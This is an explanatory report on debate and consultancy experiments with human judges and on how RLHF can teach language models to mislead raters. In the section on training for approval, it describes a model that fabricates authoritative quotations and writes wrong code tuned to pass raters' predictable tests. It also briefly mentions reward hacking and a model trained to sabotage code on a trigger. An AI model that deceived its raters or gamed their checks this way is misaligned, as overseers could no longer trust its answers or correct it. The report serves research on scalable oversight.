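# What experiments with human judges show about persuasive but wrong arguments on value questions

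## What do these experiments ask human judges to do?

Developers of AI systems rely on people to tell good answers from bad ones, but people sometimes approve an answer only because someone argued well for it. These experiments measure how often that happens. A human judge answers a question after hearing from one or two arguers, who may be people or AI systems and may be defending the wrong answer. The experimenters know the correct answer to each question, so they can count the judge's mistakes.

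These mistakes matter because of how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model scores each answer, and the gap between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer one answer to the other. Developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

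*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out the usual formulas. The probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If three raters in four prefer y, its reward is higher by ln 3, about 1.1. In the idealised case, training multiplies the model's original probability for each answer by e^(βr), where β is how strongly the developers optimise for reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. In this example, training multiplies the probability of y relative to y′ by three if β = 1 and by nine if β = 2.

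That calculation does not include correctness. When a program can check the answer, by running tests on code or verifying a proof, a reward that favours wrong answers means that somebody wrote the check badly. In RLHF, as Shapira and colleagues point out, the same bias reflects what raters liked. Raters do not always prefer the truth. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of preference data, which found that raters were more likely to choose responses that matched a user's views. Developers cannot catch every bias by checking whether raters agree with one another, because raters who share a bias will agree.

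### A session with one arguer, and a session with two

The two standard tests are consultancy, in which one arguer defends one answer, and debate, in which two arguers defend opposing answers before the same judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran both with questions about science-fiction stories. Only the arguers had read the story. Because the stories are invented, a judge could rarely work out the answer from general knowledge.

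In a consultancy session, the judge sees a question and two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The experimenters randomly assign one of the answers to the arguer, called the consultant, who therefore defends the wrong answer half the time. The judge and consultant then take turns. The consultant can write up to 1,500 characters a turn, including up to 500 characters quoted from the story. The software highlights these quotations, so the judge knows they are genuine, but the judge can't safely trust anything else the consultant writes. The judge can ask questions, object, or demand evidence on a particular point, and decides when to end the session.

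Debate adds an opponent and halves each arguer's allowance, which keeps the total amount of argument per round the same:

1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and writes down a starting probability for each.
2. Both debaters write opening statements at the same time, so that neither can see the other's.
3. The judge replies with questions or comments and revised probabilities, which both debaters can read.
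4. Debater A responds, then debater B. The judge sees neither speech until both are in, because the debater defending the wrong answer often takes longer and the delay would be a clue.
5. The judge either asks for another round or stops. On stopping, the current probabilities become the verdict, and everyone learns the correct answer.

The scoring gives judges a reason to report what they really think. A judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before any deduction for extra rounds, a judge who ends at 90 per cent on the right answer scores about −0.15, one who stays at 50 per cent scores −1, and one who ends at 90 per cent on the wrong answer scores about −3.3. Each extra round lowers the score by 0.05 because debaters with unlimited time could end up showing the judge the whole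 story.

Later studies changed parts of this design. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used AI arguers and three fixed rounds. Its judges gave a true-or-false verdict, with a confidence from 0 to 100, before and after the session. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also recorded verdicts before and after, but its judges read a finished AI debate with three short turns per side. Recording a verdict beforehand lets experimenters distinguish judges whom the arguer misled from those who were already wrong.

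Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a single non-expert deals with a single source that knows more and may be unreliable. Consultancy differs in that the consultant misleads on purpose when assigned the wrong answer. The consultant is also wrong exactly half the time, while a trained model may be wrong less often.

Other researchers think this forced assignment makes consultancy too easy to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), who used language models as judges, called it a weak baseline for that reason in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer "open" consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend and so never has to argue for one it wouldn't endorse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports tests of that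 version with participants. The criticism is fair if the aim is to show that debate is better than consultancy, but forced assignment seems better for studying how judges respond to persuasive wrong answers, because it produces many wrong answers to test. Since the experimenters set how often the consultant defends a wrong answer, the resulting error rates don't estimate how often a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use.

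### The premise behind debate

Debate was proposed as a way to train AI systems before anyone used it to test judges. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for supervising systems on tasks too complicated for a person to check directly. Two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Each agent is trained to win as often as it can, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

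The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Training will favour honesty if the claim holds, because an agent that lies will lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, but it will produce skilled liars if the claim fails.

Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until it reaches a statement that the human can judge correctly and that the losing side can't answer. The judge doesn't have to weigh every consideration for and against each place, because two strong opponents will have steered the argument to the point that decides it. Here that point is how long a passport takes, which a judge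 can look up, even though the original question is about what somebody would enjoy.

In the original proposal, neither agent has to lie, and both may even give the same answer. Experimenters assign one side a false answer to directly test the premise that an honest arguer beats every liar. If that premise holds, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play well should learn to be honest.

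Irving and colleagues worried about several ways debate could fail, one of which comes up repeatedly in the later experiments. An agent may open with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The opponent has only a short debate in which to respond, and the best rebuttal may depend on premises that both agents accept but the judge does not. People are prone to belief bias, which means that they rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion rather than by its logic. The suggested remedies included taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, and finding out which kinds of question people judge badly so that debate isn't used for those. Irving and colleagues also said that the method is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side near the end of the debate, which can be checked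 without an answer key.

"AI safety via debate" reports informal games in which two debaters argued before a judge about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won. The paper acknowledges that a reader could accept this result and still doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions, where the judge's first moral reaction might itself be wrong. It calls for human experiments on value judgement, among other future work.

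### The call for tests on people

Irving made that request at greater length the next year in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). Irving and Askell start from the premise that nobody can write down human values as a set of rules, so developers will have to learn them by asking people many questions. The answers will depend on the wording. "Do you prefer A or B?" may draw a different answer from "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?", and which answer better reflects what the person cares about is an empirical question. Safety researchers at the time worked mostly with video games and simple simulated worlds, but Irving and Askell expected some human weaknesses to show up only when people discussed value-laden questions in ordinary language. Since the AI systems of 2019 could not hold such a discussion, they proposed using human debaters until AI systems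 could. Irving later co-authored another paper on this theme, *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026).

In their 2019 essay, Irving and Askell also conjectured that debate amplifies whatever strengths or biases a judge already has, so that its effect is good above some threshold of ability and bad below it. A strong judge can follow an argument they could not have come up with, and will drop a bias once somebody points it out, so debate gives better answers than the judge would reach alone. A weak judge welcomes whatever supports their bias and dismisses the evidence against it, so an agent trained to win will learn to reinforce that bias.

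They called this only an intuition. They wrote that the band between good and bad might be very wide, and that the threshold might differ from question to question. The second possibility matters a good deal for value questions. If the threshold does vary, a judge who does well on questions about a short story has shown that they are above the threshold for that kind of question, and perhaps for few others.

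The authors acknowledged a difficulty with the programme. Debate is meant for questions where no other source of truth exists, so nobody can check whether it gave the right answer. They therefore advised starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, and moving towards value-laden questions later. They also suggested a way to partly check judges' answers to value-laden questions. In an existing study of hiring, researchers sent employers résumés that were identical except for names that sounded either white or African American, and the name changed the chance of a reply. No one can say whether a given applicant deserved the job, but most people would agree that the name should not decide it. An experimenter could therefore test whether a few steps of debate make judges less sensitive to the name.

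### Three kinds of question

Experimenters have mostly followed the advice about where to start. The relevant questions fall into three groups, and what counts as a wrong answer differs among them.

Some questions are factual, and the experimenters have an answer key that the judge has no particular reason to dispute. These include the short-story questions and those of Carro and colleagues, who asked about scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft.

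Other questions are factual but politically contested. Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, and recruited judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views about the disease. The experts' verdicts serve as the correct answers, but some judges already distrusted the experts before the experiment began.

Value tradeoffs are choices in which each option serves something worth having and people disagree about the weights. Experimenters have no answer key for the verdict in these cases. Some mathematical work on debate avoids this problem by assumption. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the proofs as treating the human's individual judgements as defining what is correct. That assumption is reasonable for a theorem, but it doesn't help someone find out whether a clever argument can lead those judgements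 astray.

Most of the experiments use the two factual kinds of question. In their survey of earlier work on debate, Carro and colleagues mention only one study that used subjective questions.

From here on, this report uses an invented example of a value tradeoff. A hospital can pay for only one of two programmes. Programme A gives 100 patients one extra year of life each, or 100 life-years in total. Programme B gives 8 patients ten extra years each, or 80 in total. An AI system recommends one programme and argues for it, and a rater must approve or reject the recommendation.

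Part of this question has a checkable answer. If the system claims that B yields more life-years in total, the claim is false, and anyone can verify that a rater who accepts it has made a mistake. But the system can accept every figure and still argue that ten years is long enough to raise a child while one year mostly postpones death, or, for the other side, that a hospital should not turn away 100 people to help 8. A rater may find either argument convincing. Whichever recommendation the rater approves, RLHF will train the system to produce more answers like it.

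## How often does a misleading expert win when the judge cannot see the evidence?

The first experiments that put this kind of debate before human judges found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, from the QuALITY question set. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers. Each writer read a story and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three short extracts. Half the arguments defended a wrong answer. Writers earned ten cents each time a judge picked a correct answer they had defended and fifty cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

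The 194 judges worked online and had 90 seconds per question. They always had the whole story, either alone, with the writers' extracts for both answers, or with the extracts and the arguments. In about half the questions, the wrong answer had both fooled hurried readers and struck careful readers as the most plausible alternative. On those questions, judges were right 68.0 per cent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with the extracts added, and 71.7 per cent with the extracts and arguments added. On the other questions, too, judges did best with the extracts but no arguments, and worst with the story alone.

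Two arguments written separately are not much of a debate, so the group ran another experiment with rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. The 16 judges, chosen for doing well in a pilot, had five minutes per judgement and could abstain. With extracts alone, they were right on 74.8 per cent of questions and wrong on 17.5 per cent. When they also saw arguments and rebuttals, they were right on 72.2 per cent and wrong on 20.7 per cent. The researchers then changed the incentives so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure. Errors fell to between 13 and 14 per cent, with or without the arguments. Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

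### Hiding the story

Judges in both experiments could skim the story. Michael and colleagues, a group that included two of the same researchers, suspected this was one reason the arguments had made so little difference. Their 2023 experiment hid the story from the judge, so the arguers had evidence the judge lacked, which researchers call information asymmetry. Judges could also keep asking for more rounds, so a debater who lied always faced the possibility of another reply.

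The 19 participants, all employed by New York University at the time, took turns as arguers and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of training in Jewish legal argument. The questions were hard enough that most readers with 45 seconds to look at the story had got them wrong, though readers with unlimited time had got them right. In 91 per cent of the debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent, so the judge's eventual belief came from the session.

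Judges were right in 84 per cent of the 154 debates and 74 per cent of the 96 consultancies. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, and because a few of the questions were arguable, the researchers put the practical ceiling at about 92.5 per cent. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. Under the scoring rule, consultancy judges averaged −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by giving each answer a 50 per cent chance at the start and stopping there. Debate judges averaged −0.89.

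When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40 per cent of the time. Judges knew which answer the consultant was defending and that it was wrong half the time, so a judge could avoid ever being fooled by rejecting every answer, including the correct ones. The false positive rate should therefore be compared with how often judges accepted correct answers, not just with the 50 per cent that a coin toss would produce. Michael and colleagues do not report that acceptance rate for human consultants, but if the sessions split evenly between right and wrong answers, the overall accuracy of 74 per cent implies that it was about 88 per cent.

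Judges treated AI consultants differently. The researchers ran another 76 consultancies with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Judges accepted its wrong answers only 13 per cent of the time, but they also accepted its correct answers only 74 per cent of the time. GPT-4 lied clumsily, and judges who caught it in a lie could confidently reject its answer. Some judges remained suspicious even when it was honest. The 13 per cent figure comes from a 2023 model and is a poor guide to how often current systems could mislead judges.

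The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy is weak evidence by itself. The difference just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after an adjustment for which judges took part), and with samples of this size the true gap could be anywhere from roughly zero to 20 points. The two conditions also didn't run side by side. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers didn't develop the consultancy test until June, and the mix of participants changed over those months.

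The judges also had more help than most raters get. They learned the correct answer after every session, and the group met regularly to review sessions that had gone wrong. Judges shared tactics for consultancy, such as asking the consultant to extend a particular quotation, asking for passages from parts of the story that nobody had mentioned, or describing events that would make the other answer true and seeing how the consultant disproved them. Consultants also learned tactics. A dishonest one could say that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or pretend to cooperate. The 40 per cent figure therefore comes from judges who had practised against an answer key, which nobody can provide for a value tradeoff.

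### More persuasive arguers

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found the same gap in a larger experiment with AI arguers. The human judges again could not see the stories, which came from the QuALITY set, and they got no feedback after an initial training period. The researchers recruited 30 people and kept 21 based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, without using the answer key. In the main test, on 47 questions, judges made 953 judgements after three rounds of argument. They were right 88 per cent of the time in debate and 78 per cent in consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time.

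This is firmer evidence than the earlier study provides. When judges read a finished transcript, they did clearly better with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.001), and debate also did better in every preliminary trial that compared the two. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the researchers, since questions let judges steer the debate towards their doubts. Discarding debate verdicts given with less than 75 per cent confidence kept 65 per cent of the questions and raised accuracy to 94 per cent. Pooling several judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised debate accuracy to between 95 and 98 per cent.

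Khan and colleagues also claim, in their paper's title, that judges do better when the debaters are more persuasive. To make a model more persuasive, they had it write up to 32 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the version most likely to win over the judge. Neither model used the answer key. The researchers then ran tournaments and gave each arguer an Elo rating, as in chess. If two arguers have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)), so an arguer with a 200-point lead should win about 76 per cent of the time.

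With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. A better debater finds better quotations and more of the flaws in the other side's case, which helped the debater with the correct answer more than the one with the wrong answer. In consultancy, there is no opponent to find the flaws. Khan and colleagues suggest that because the models were already good at defending correct answers, choosing among many drafts helped most with wrong answers, by giving the consultant a chance to find a deceptive approach that worked.

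There is less evidence from human judges. In one smaller trial, they heard two weaker models, Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 (rated −60), whereas the model in the main test was rated 141. Debate accuracy was lower with both. The weaker models were also less convincing as consultants, since the judges' accuracy depended less on whether the consultant was right or wrong. But human judges did about equally well with the two weaker models, although AI judges had rated one almost 140 points above the other. Evidently, AI judges and people are not persuaded by quite the same things, and the rising and falling curves come from AI judges. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern in their sessions with human judges. When skilled people replaced GPT-4, debate accuracy rose from 78 to 84 per cent and consultancy accuracy fell from 80 to 74, though neither change was statistically significant.

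Later work, also with AI judges, has supported the claim about debate more than the claim about consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, rather than just picking the best of several drafts, and found that judges became more accurate. When the researchers trained consultants to persuade a judge in a single turn, accuracy rose slightly with the consultant's skill rather than falling, but the change was not statistically significant. It is therefore reasonably safe to say that skill on both sides of a debate about a hidden text helps the judge. It is plausible that a more skilful lone adviser makes judges less accurate, but the evidence for this is less consistent.

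### Do judges fall for fluent writing?

Both research teams read the sessions in which judges went wrong and labelled the causes. Most of the labels were for something other than good writing by the misleading expert. The figures below are percentages of the mistakes in each format. A mistake could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100.

| Cause of the mistake | Michael and colleagues, consultancy | Michael and colleagues, debate | Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Khan and colleagues, debate |
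|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52 | – | 74 | – |
| Arguer with the correct answer used the evidence badly | 20 | 46 | 13 | 67 |
| Judge overlooked an argument or a piece of evidence | 20 | 38 | 11 | 25 |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 24 | 29 | 3 | 5 |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8 | 8 | no such label | no such label |

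In consultancy, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer usually misleads by omission, quoting passages that seem to support it and leaving out the one that would refute it. Khan and colleagues point out that when the judge asks for contrary evidence and gets none, the judge can't tell whether an honest consultant has none to give or a dishonest one is withholding it. In a debate, the opponent solves this problem by quoting the missing passage. Most of the remaining mistakes in their debates happened because the debater with the correct answer failed to find the right quotation or repeated one the judge had already seen.

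The percentages in Michael and colleagues' tables imply that judges were mistaken in about 25 consultancies and 24 debates. The 8 per cent for rhetoric is therefore only about two of each, while omission accounts for about 13 consultancies. That difference is substantial even with such small counts, and it is consistent with judges' own reports. When Khan and colleagues sent their judges a questionnaire, 81 per cent of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on the quotations.

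Still, these tables may understate how much good writing misleads people. A researcher who has the story can see that a consultant left out a crucial passage, but can't tell from a transcript whether a judge found a weak argument convincing because it read smoothly. The judge may not know either. Some of the other labels also overlap with style. In 24 per cent of the mistaken consultancies and 29 per cent of the mistaken debates, the arguer had played to a false intuition of the judge's, which has more to do with persuasion than with hidden evidence. Michael and colleagues used another label for judges who decided on superficial features of how the honest arguer behaved, and applied it to 8 per cent of the mistakes in consultancy and 13 per cent in debate.

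A better test would keep the evidence fixed and change only the prose around it. No experiment here does quite that, but two come close. Khan and colleagues gave AI judges the quotations either alone or with the arguments. The judges did better with the quotations alone, so the prose helped the side with the wrong answer. Parrish and colleagues made the same comparison with people in their first experiment, and accuracy was again slightly higher without the arguments. They also found that every ten extra words in an argument raised the chance that a judge would choose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points, although arguments for wrong answers were no longer than arguments for right ones. These effects are modest, but they suggest that prose can persuade judges somewhat more than the evidence justifies.

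In the hospital example, a system recommending programme A could leave out a trial that did not find the extra year of life. A rater who accepted the recommendation would then be making the most common mistake in the table. The argument that ten years is long enough to raise a child does not rely on hidden evidence. If it misleads anyone, it does so in some other way, which the story experiments were not designed to detect.

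### Questions without hidden evidence

Some researchers worried that hiding a text from the judge was too artificial a handicap. Future AI systems may surpass people in reasoning or technical knowledge, and a verified quotation does not close that kind of gap. Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore compared three tasks that hid an article from the judge with six that hid nothing, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. The arguers were language models and so were the judges, which were mostly weaker, so the accuracy figures are not estimates for people. The study is useful for its breadth, since repeating nine tasks under several formats with human judges would be expensive.

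Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When judges could not see the article, all but the weakest judge also did better with a debate than with no help at all, which is a more demanding comparison. Judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped less or not at all. One mid-strength judge, GPT-3.5, did somewhat better after a debate (p = 0.037), while another, Gemini Pro 1.0, showed no significant difference. The weakest judge and the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters, both did worse with a debate than without one. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions directly rather than to assess debates. If so, some practice might change the result.

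These findings help to explain why the 2022 experiments found no benefit from debate but the 2023 experiment found one. Unlike the earlier experiments, Michael and colleagues hid the story, allowed more rounds and let judges ask questions. Khan and colleagues later found that questions from the judge made no difference to debate, and neither they nor Kenton and colleagues found that extra rounds made AI judges more accurate in debate. The hidden story is therefore the most likely reason for the difference. Debate helps a judge most when one side can produce evidence that the judge would otherwise never have seen.

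In experiments at OpenAI in 2020, people debated counterintuitive physics problems, where the difficulty lies in the reasoning. According to Michael and colleagues, the dishonest debater could build a long argument out of many small pieces. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither could confidently say which piece contained the mistake. Michael and colleagues saw little of this in their own debates, where the deciding fact was usually in a sentence that somebody could quote. They also listed ethical and political questions among those on which debate might work differently, and noted that they had not tested judges who began with strong opinions. Rahman and colleagues have since studied such judges in their work on COVID-19 claims.

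### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

The case for debate depends largely on it beating consultancy, but forced assignment may make consultancy too easy to beat. It makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, and few people would use a real assistant that was wrong that often.

Michael and colleagues give two reasons for making the consultant wrong half the time. First, it makes consultancy comparable to debate, where one of the two answers is always wrong. If the consultant were right 90 per cent of the time, a judge could score 90 per cent by always agreeing, and the result wouldn't measure the judge's ability to catch errors. Second, they want to test the worst case, because they think deception may become more common and harder to spot as models trained with RLHF grow more skilled. Kenton and colleagues say the evidence for debate would be stronger if it clearly beat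 judges answering without help, but their study doesn't show this on tasks where no information is hidden from the judge.

Another objection seems more serious to me. Unlike consultancy, debate gives the judge a case for the other answer and lets each side attack the other's case. If most of the benefit comes from hearing a case for the other answer, developers could get most of it without a debate, by showing raters the best case for each answer.

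*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* roughly separates the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of rebuttal. It compares debate and ordinary consultancy with a "double consultancy", in which the AI judge sees a consultant's case for each answer but the consultants do not respond to one another. On questions the researchers classed as easy, judges were right 73.5 per cent of the time with one consultant, 82.2 per cent with two, and 82.5 per cent with a debate. On hard questions, they were right 56.7, 62.0 and 65.7 per cent of the time. Hearing the other side therefore accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage on easy questions and somewhat more than half of it on hard ones. Rebuttal seems to help only when the question is difficult, though I'd want to see the comparison repeated with human judges. This is consistent with the Parrish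 experiments, in which extracts from both sides helped without any rebuttal.

The remaining proposal is to let the consultant choose its answer. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by asking each model the question directly and keeping only the sessions in which it had defended the answer it would have given anyway. These "open" consultants were right on 88 per cent of the questions with a hidden article, 84 per cent of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71 per cent of those with images. The judges agreed with them about equally often whether they were right or wrong. This gives good overall accuracy but very poor error detection. A judge who always agrees with an adviser who is right 88 per cent of the time will also be right 88 per cent of the time, but will catch none of the adviser's mistakes.

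"Open debate" adds an opponent, who has to argue against the answer the first debater prefers. With an opponent, judges caught many more of the first debater's errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. On the questions with a hidden article, judges were still more accurate overall under open consultancy. Which format is better depends on how the verdicts will be used. Someone who just wants an answer may reasonably prefer the usually reliable adviser. A developer using the verdicts to train a model has more reason to worry about approved mistakes, because training will reinforce them.

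In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, judges were worse at catching wrong answers that the consultant had chosen than wrong answers that the experimenters had assigned. The researchers' explanation is that assigned errors fall on easy and hard questions alike, and an easy question often has no good case for the wrong answer. A capable model choosing its own answers errs mainly on hard questions, where the wrong answer is plausible enough to mislead the model too. Assigning the wrong answer half the time makes wrong answers more frequent than in ordinary use, but it may also make each one easier to catch, so forced assignment may not exaggerate the danger.

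## What makes a wrong answer convincing to a careful rater?

In most of the experiments so far, arguers defended wrong answers because the experimenters told them to. A chatbot gets no such instruction during RLHF, but its developers reward answers that people approve of, and it can earn that approval with a wrong answer that looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call this unintended sophistry in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which they describe as the first systematic study of it.

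They distinguish correctness, human approval and the training reward. Developers want correctness, but establishing it may take an expert with unlimited time. Human approval comes from ordinary raters with limited time. The training reward, usually a reward model's score, only approximates that approval. If the training reward misses the same errors the raters miss, answers that exploit it will often convince the raters too. Approval will then rise without any improvement in correctness.

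Reward hacking is when a model raises its reward without doing what its developers wanted. Many known cases are obvious, and anyone who looks at the result can reject it. For example, an AI system playing a boat game went round in circles hitting the same target, and a summarising model got high scores for barely readable summaries. Sophistry is harder to stop because it misleads the person checking the answer.

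### Training on approval

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with answer keys. In the reading task, Llama-2-7B, a small open model, answered questions about the QuALITY stories by choosing between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, another small model, wrote solutions to problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct if it passed every official test for its problem. Problems had 34 tests on average.

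The researchers tried two training rewards for reading. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about the stories in Khan and colleagues' work. The other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest official tests. This resembled how raters checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward matched a rater's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as two raters' verdicts matched each other (0.63).

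Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the reading answers. They had the story but only three minutes per question, which is too short to read it all. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

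Correctness barely changed under any of the three rewards. The raters' verdicts changed a good deal:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, points | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on story arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
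| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the raters' false positive rate rose by about 24 points on both versions of the reading task and by 18 on programs. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to the trained model making its mistakes on harder questions. The raters also didn't just become more trusting in general, because then some of the extra approval would have gone to correct answers. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and raters' errors by 14.4, so nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the first reading reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

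Between 71 and 90 per cent of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after RLHF, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people. Raters didn't put in less effort either. On the reading task they used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

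The raters' comments suggest how training made wrong answers more convincing. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the early inventions were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer, while the later ones looked authoritative. On a question about open-access journals, the model made up quotations full of figures on economic returns, and a rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. The model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which was hard to catch even with the story available. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before training, one argument began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, the model stuck to its answer, and its mistakes about cause and effect became subtle enough for raters to miss.

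In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the official tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3 per cent, but the rater accepted only the trained model's program. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their tests, and it contained fewer of the mistakes they usually looked for first.

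Care alone didn't protect these raters, because they checked answers in predictable ways and the training rewarded answers that would pass those checks. They had the evidence but too little time to use it, whereas the judges in Michael and colleagues' error tables mostly went wrong because a consultant withheld evidence.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs automatically, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its work when a trigger appeared. On the models trained for approval, the probe did little better than guessing.

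### Did ordinary training cause the effect?

The main criticism of this experiment concerns the training, not the human evaluation. While trying to build on the work, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each story off after about 480 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although the stories average about 5,000. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, another model, GPT-4o, judged that the shortened story did not contain enough to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, and none of the story.

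A model in that position can't learn to be right, and being right wouldn't increase its reward. The best it can do is guess and make the guess sound good. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

They then repaired the set-up for the version that used the Chatbot Arena reward by switching to a newer model, Llama 3.1, having it reason before answering, and giving the whole story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52 to about 50. They also tried the newer model with the shortened stories. It learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the original result seems to have depended on the model as well as on the missing text.

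According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, since real raters can't check everything and the judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't read the stories either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other sources of information, and that the 2024 paper never mentioned the shortened stories. They seem right on the second point at least. A reader of the original paper would have assumed that the model had a fair chance to learn the correct answers.

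Chandna and colleagues' criticism is limited because they repaired only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. For programming, they found that the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of the model's programs, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they didn't retrain that model. They also accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

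After this exchange, the 24 points shouldn't be used as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. The experiment still shows, more narrowly, that training can produce arguments that mislead people who have the evidence in front of them when the reward depends on how an argument sounds but not on whether it is right.

That narrower finding may matter more for value tradeoffs than for reading questions. Chandna and colleagues could fix the reading task by restoring access to the story. In the hospital example, a reward model with the trial data could penalise a false claim about life-years, but no document would establish which programme it should prefer.

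### Arguers who learn to exploit their judge

An opponent who points out mistakes might stop a model from learning to mislead. Recent studies have tested this by training models through debate, though on the verdicts of AI judges, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Most of this work uses mathematics, where an answer key lets researchers see when the judge starts making mistakes.

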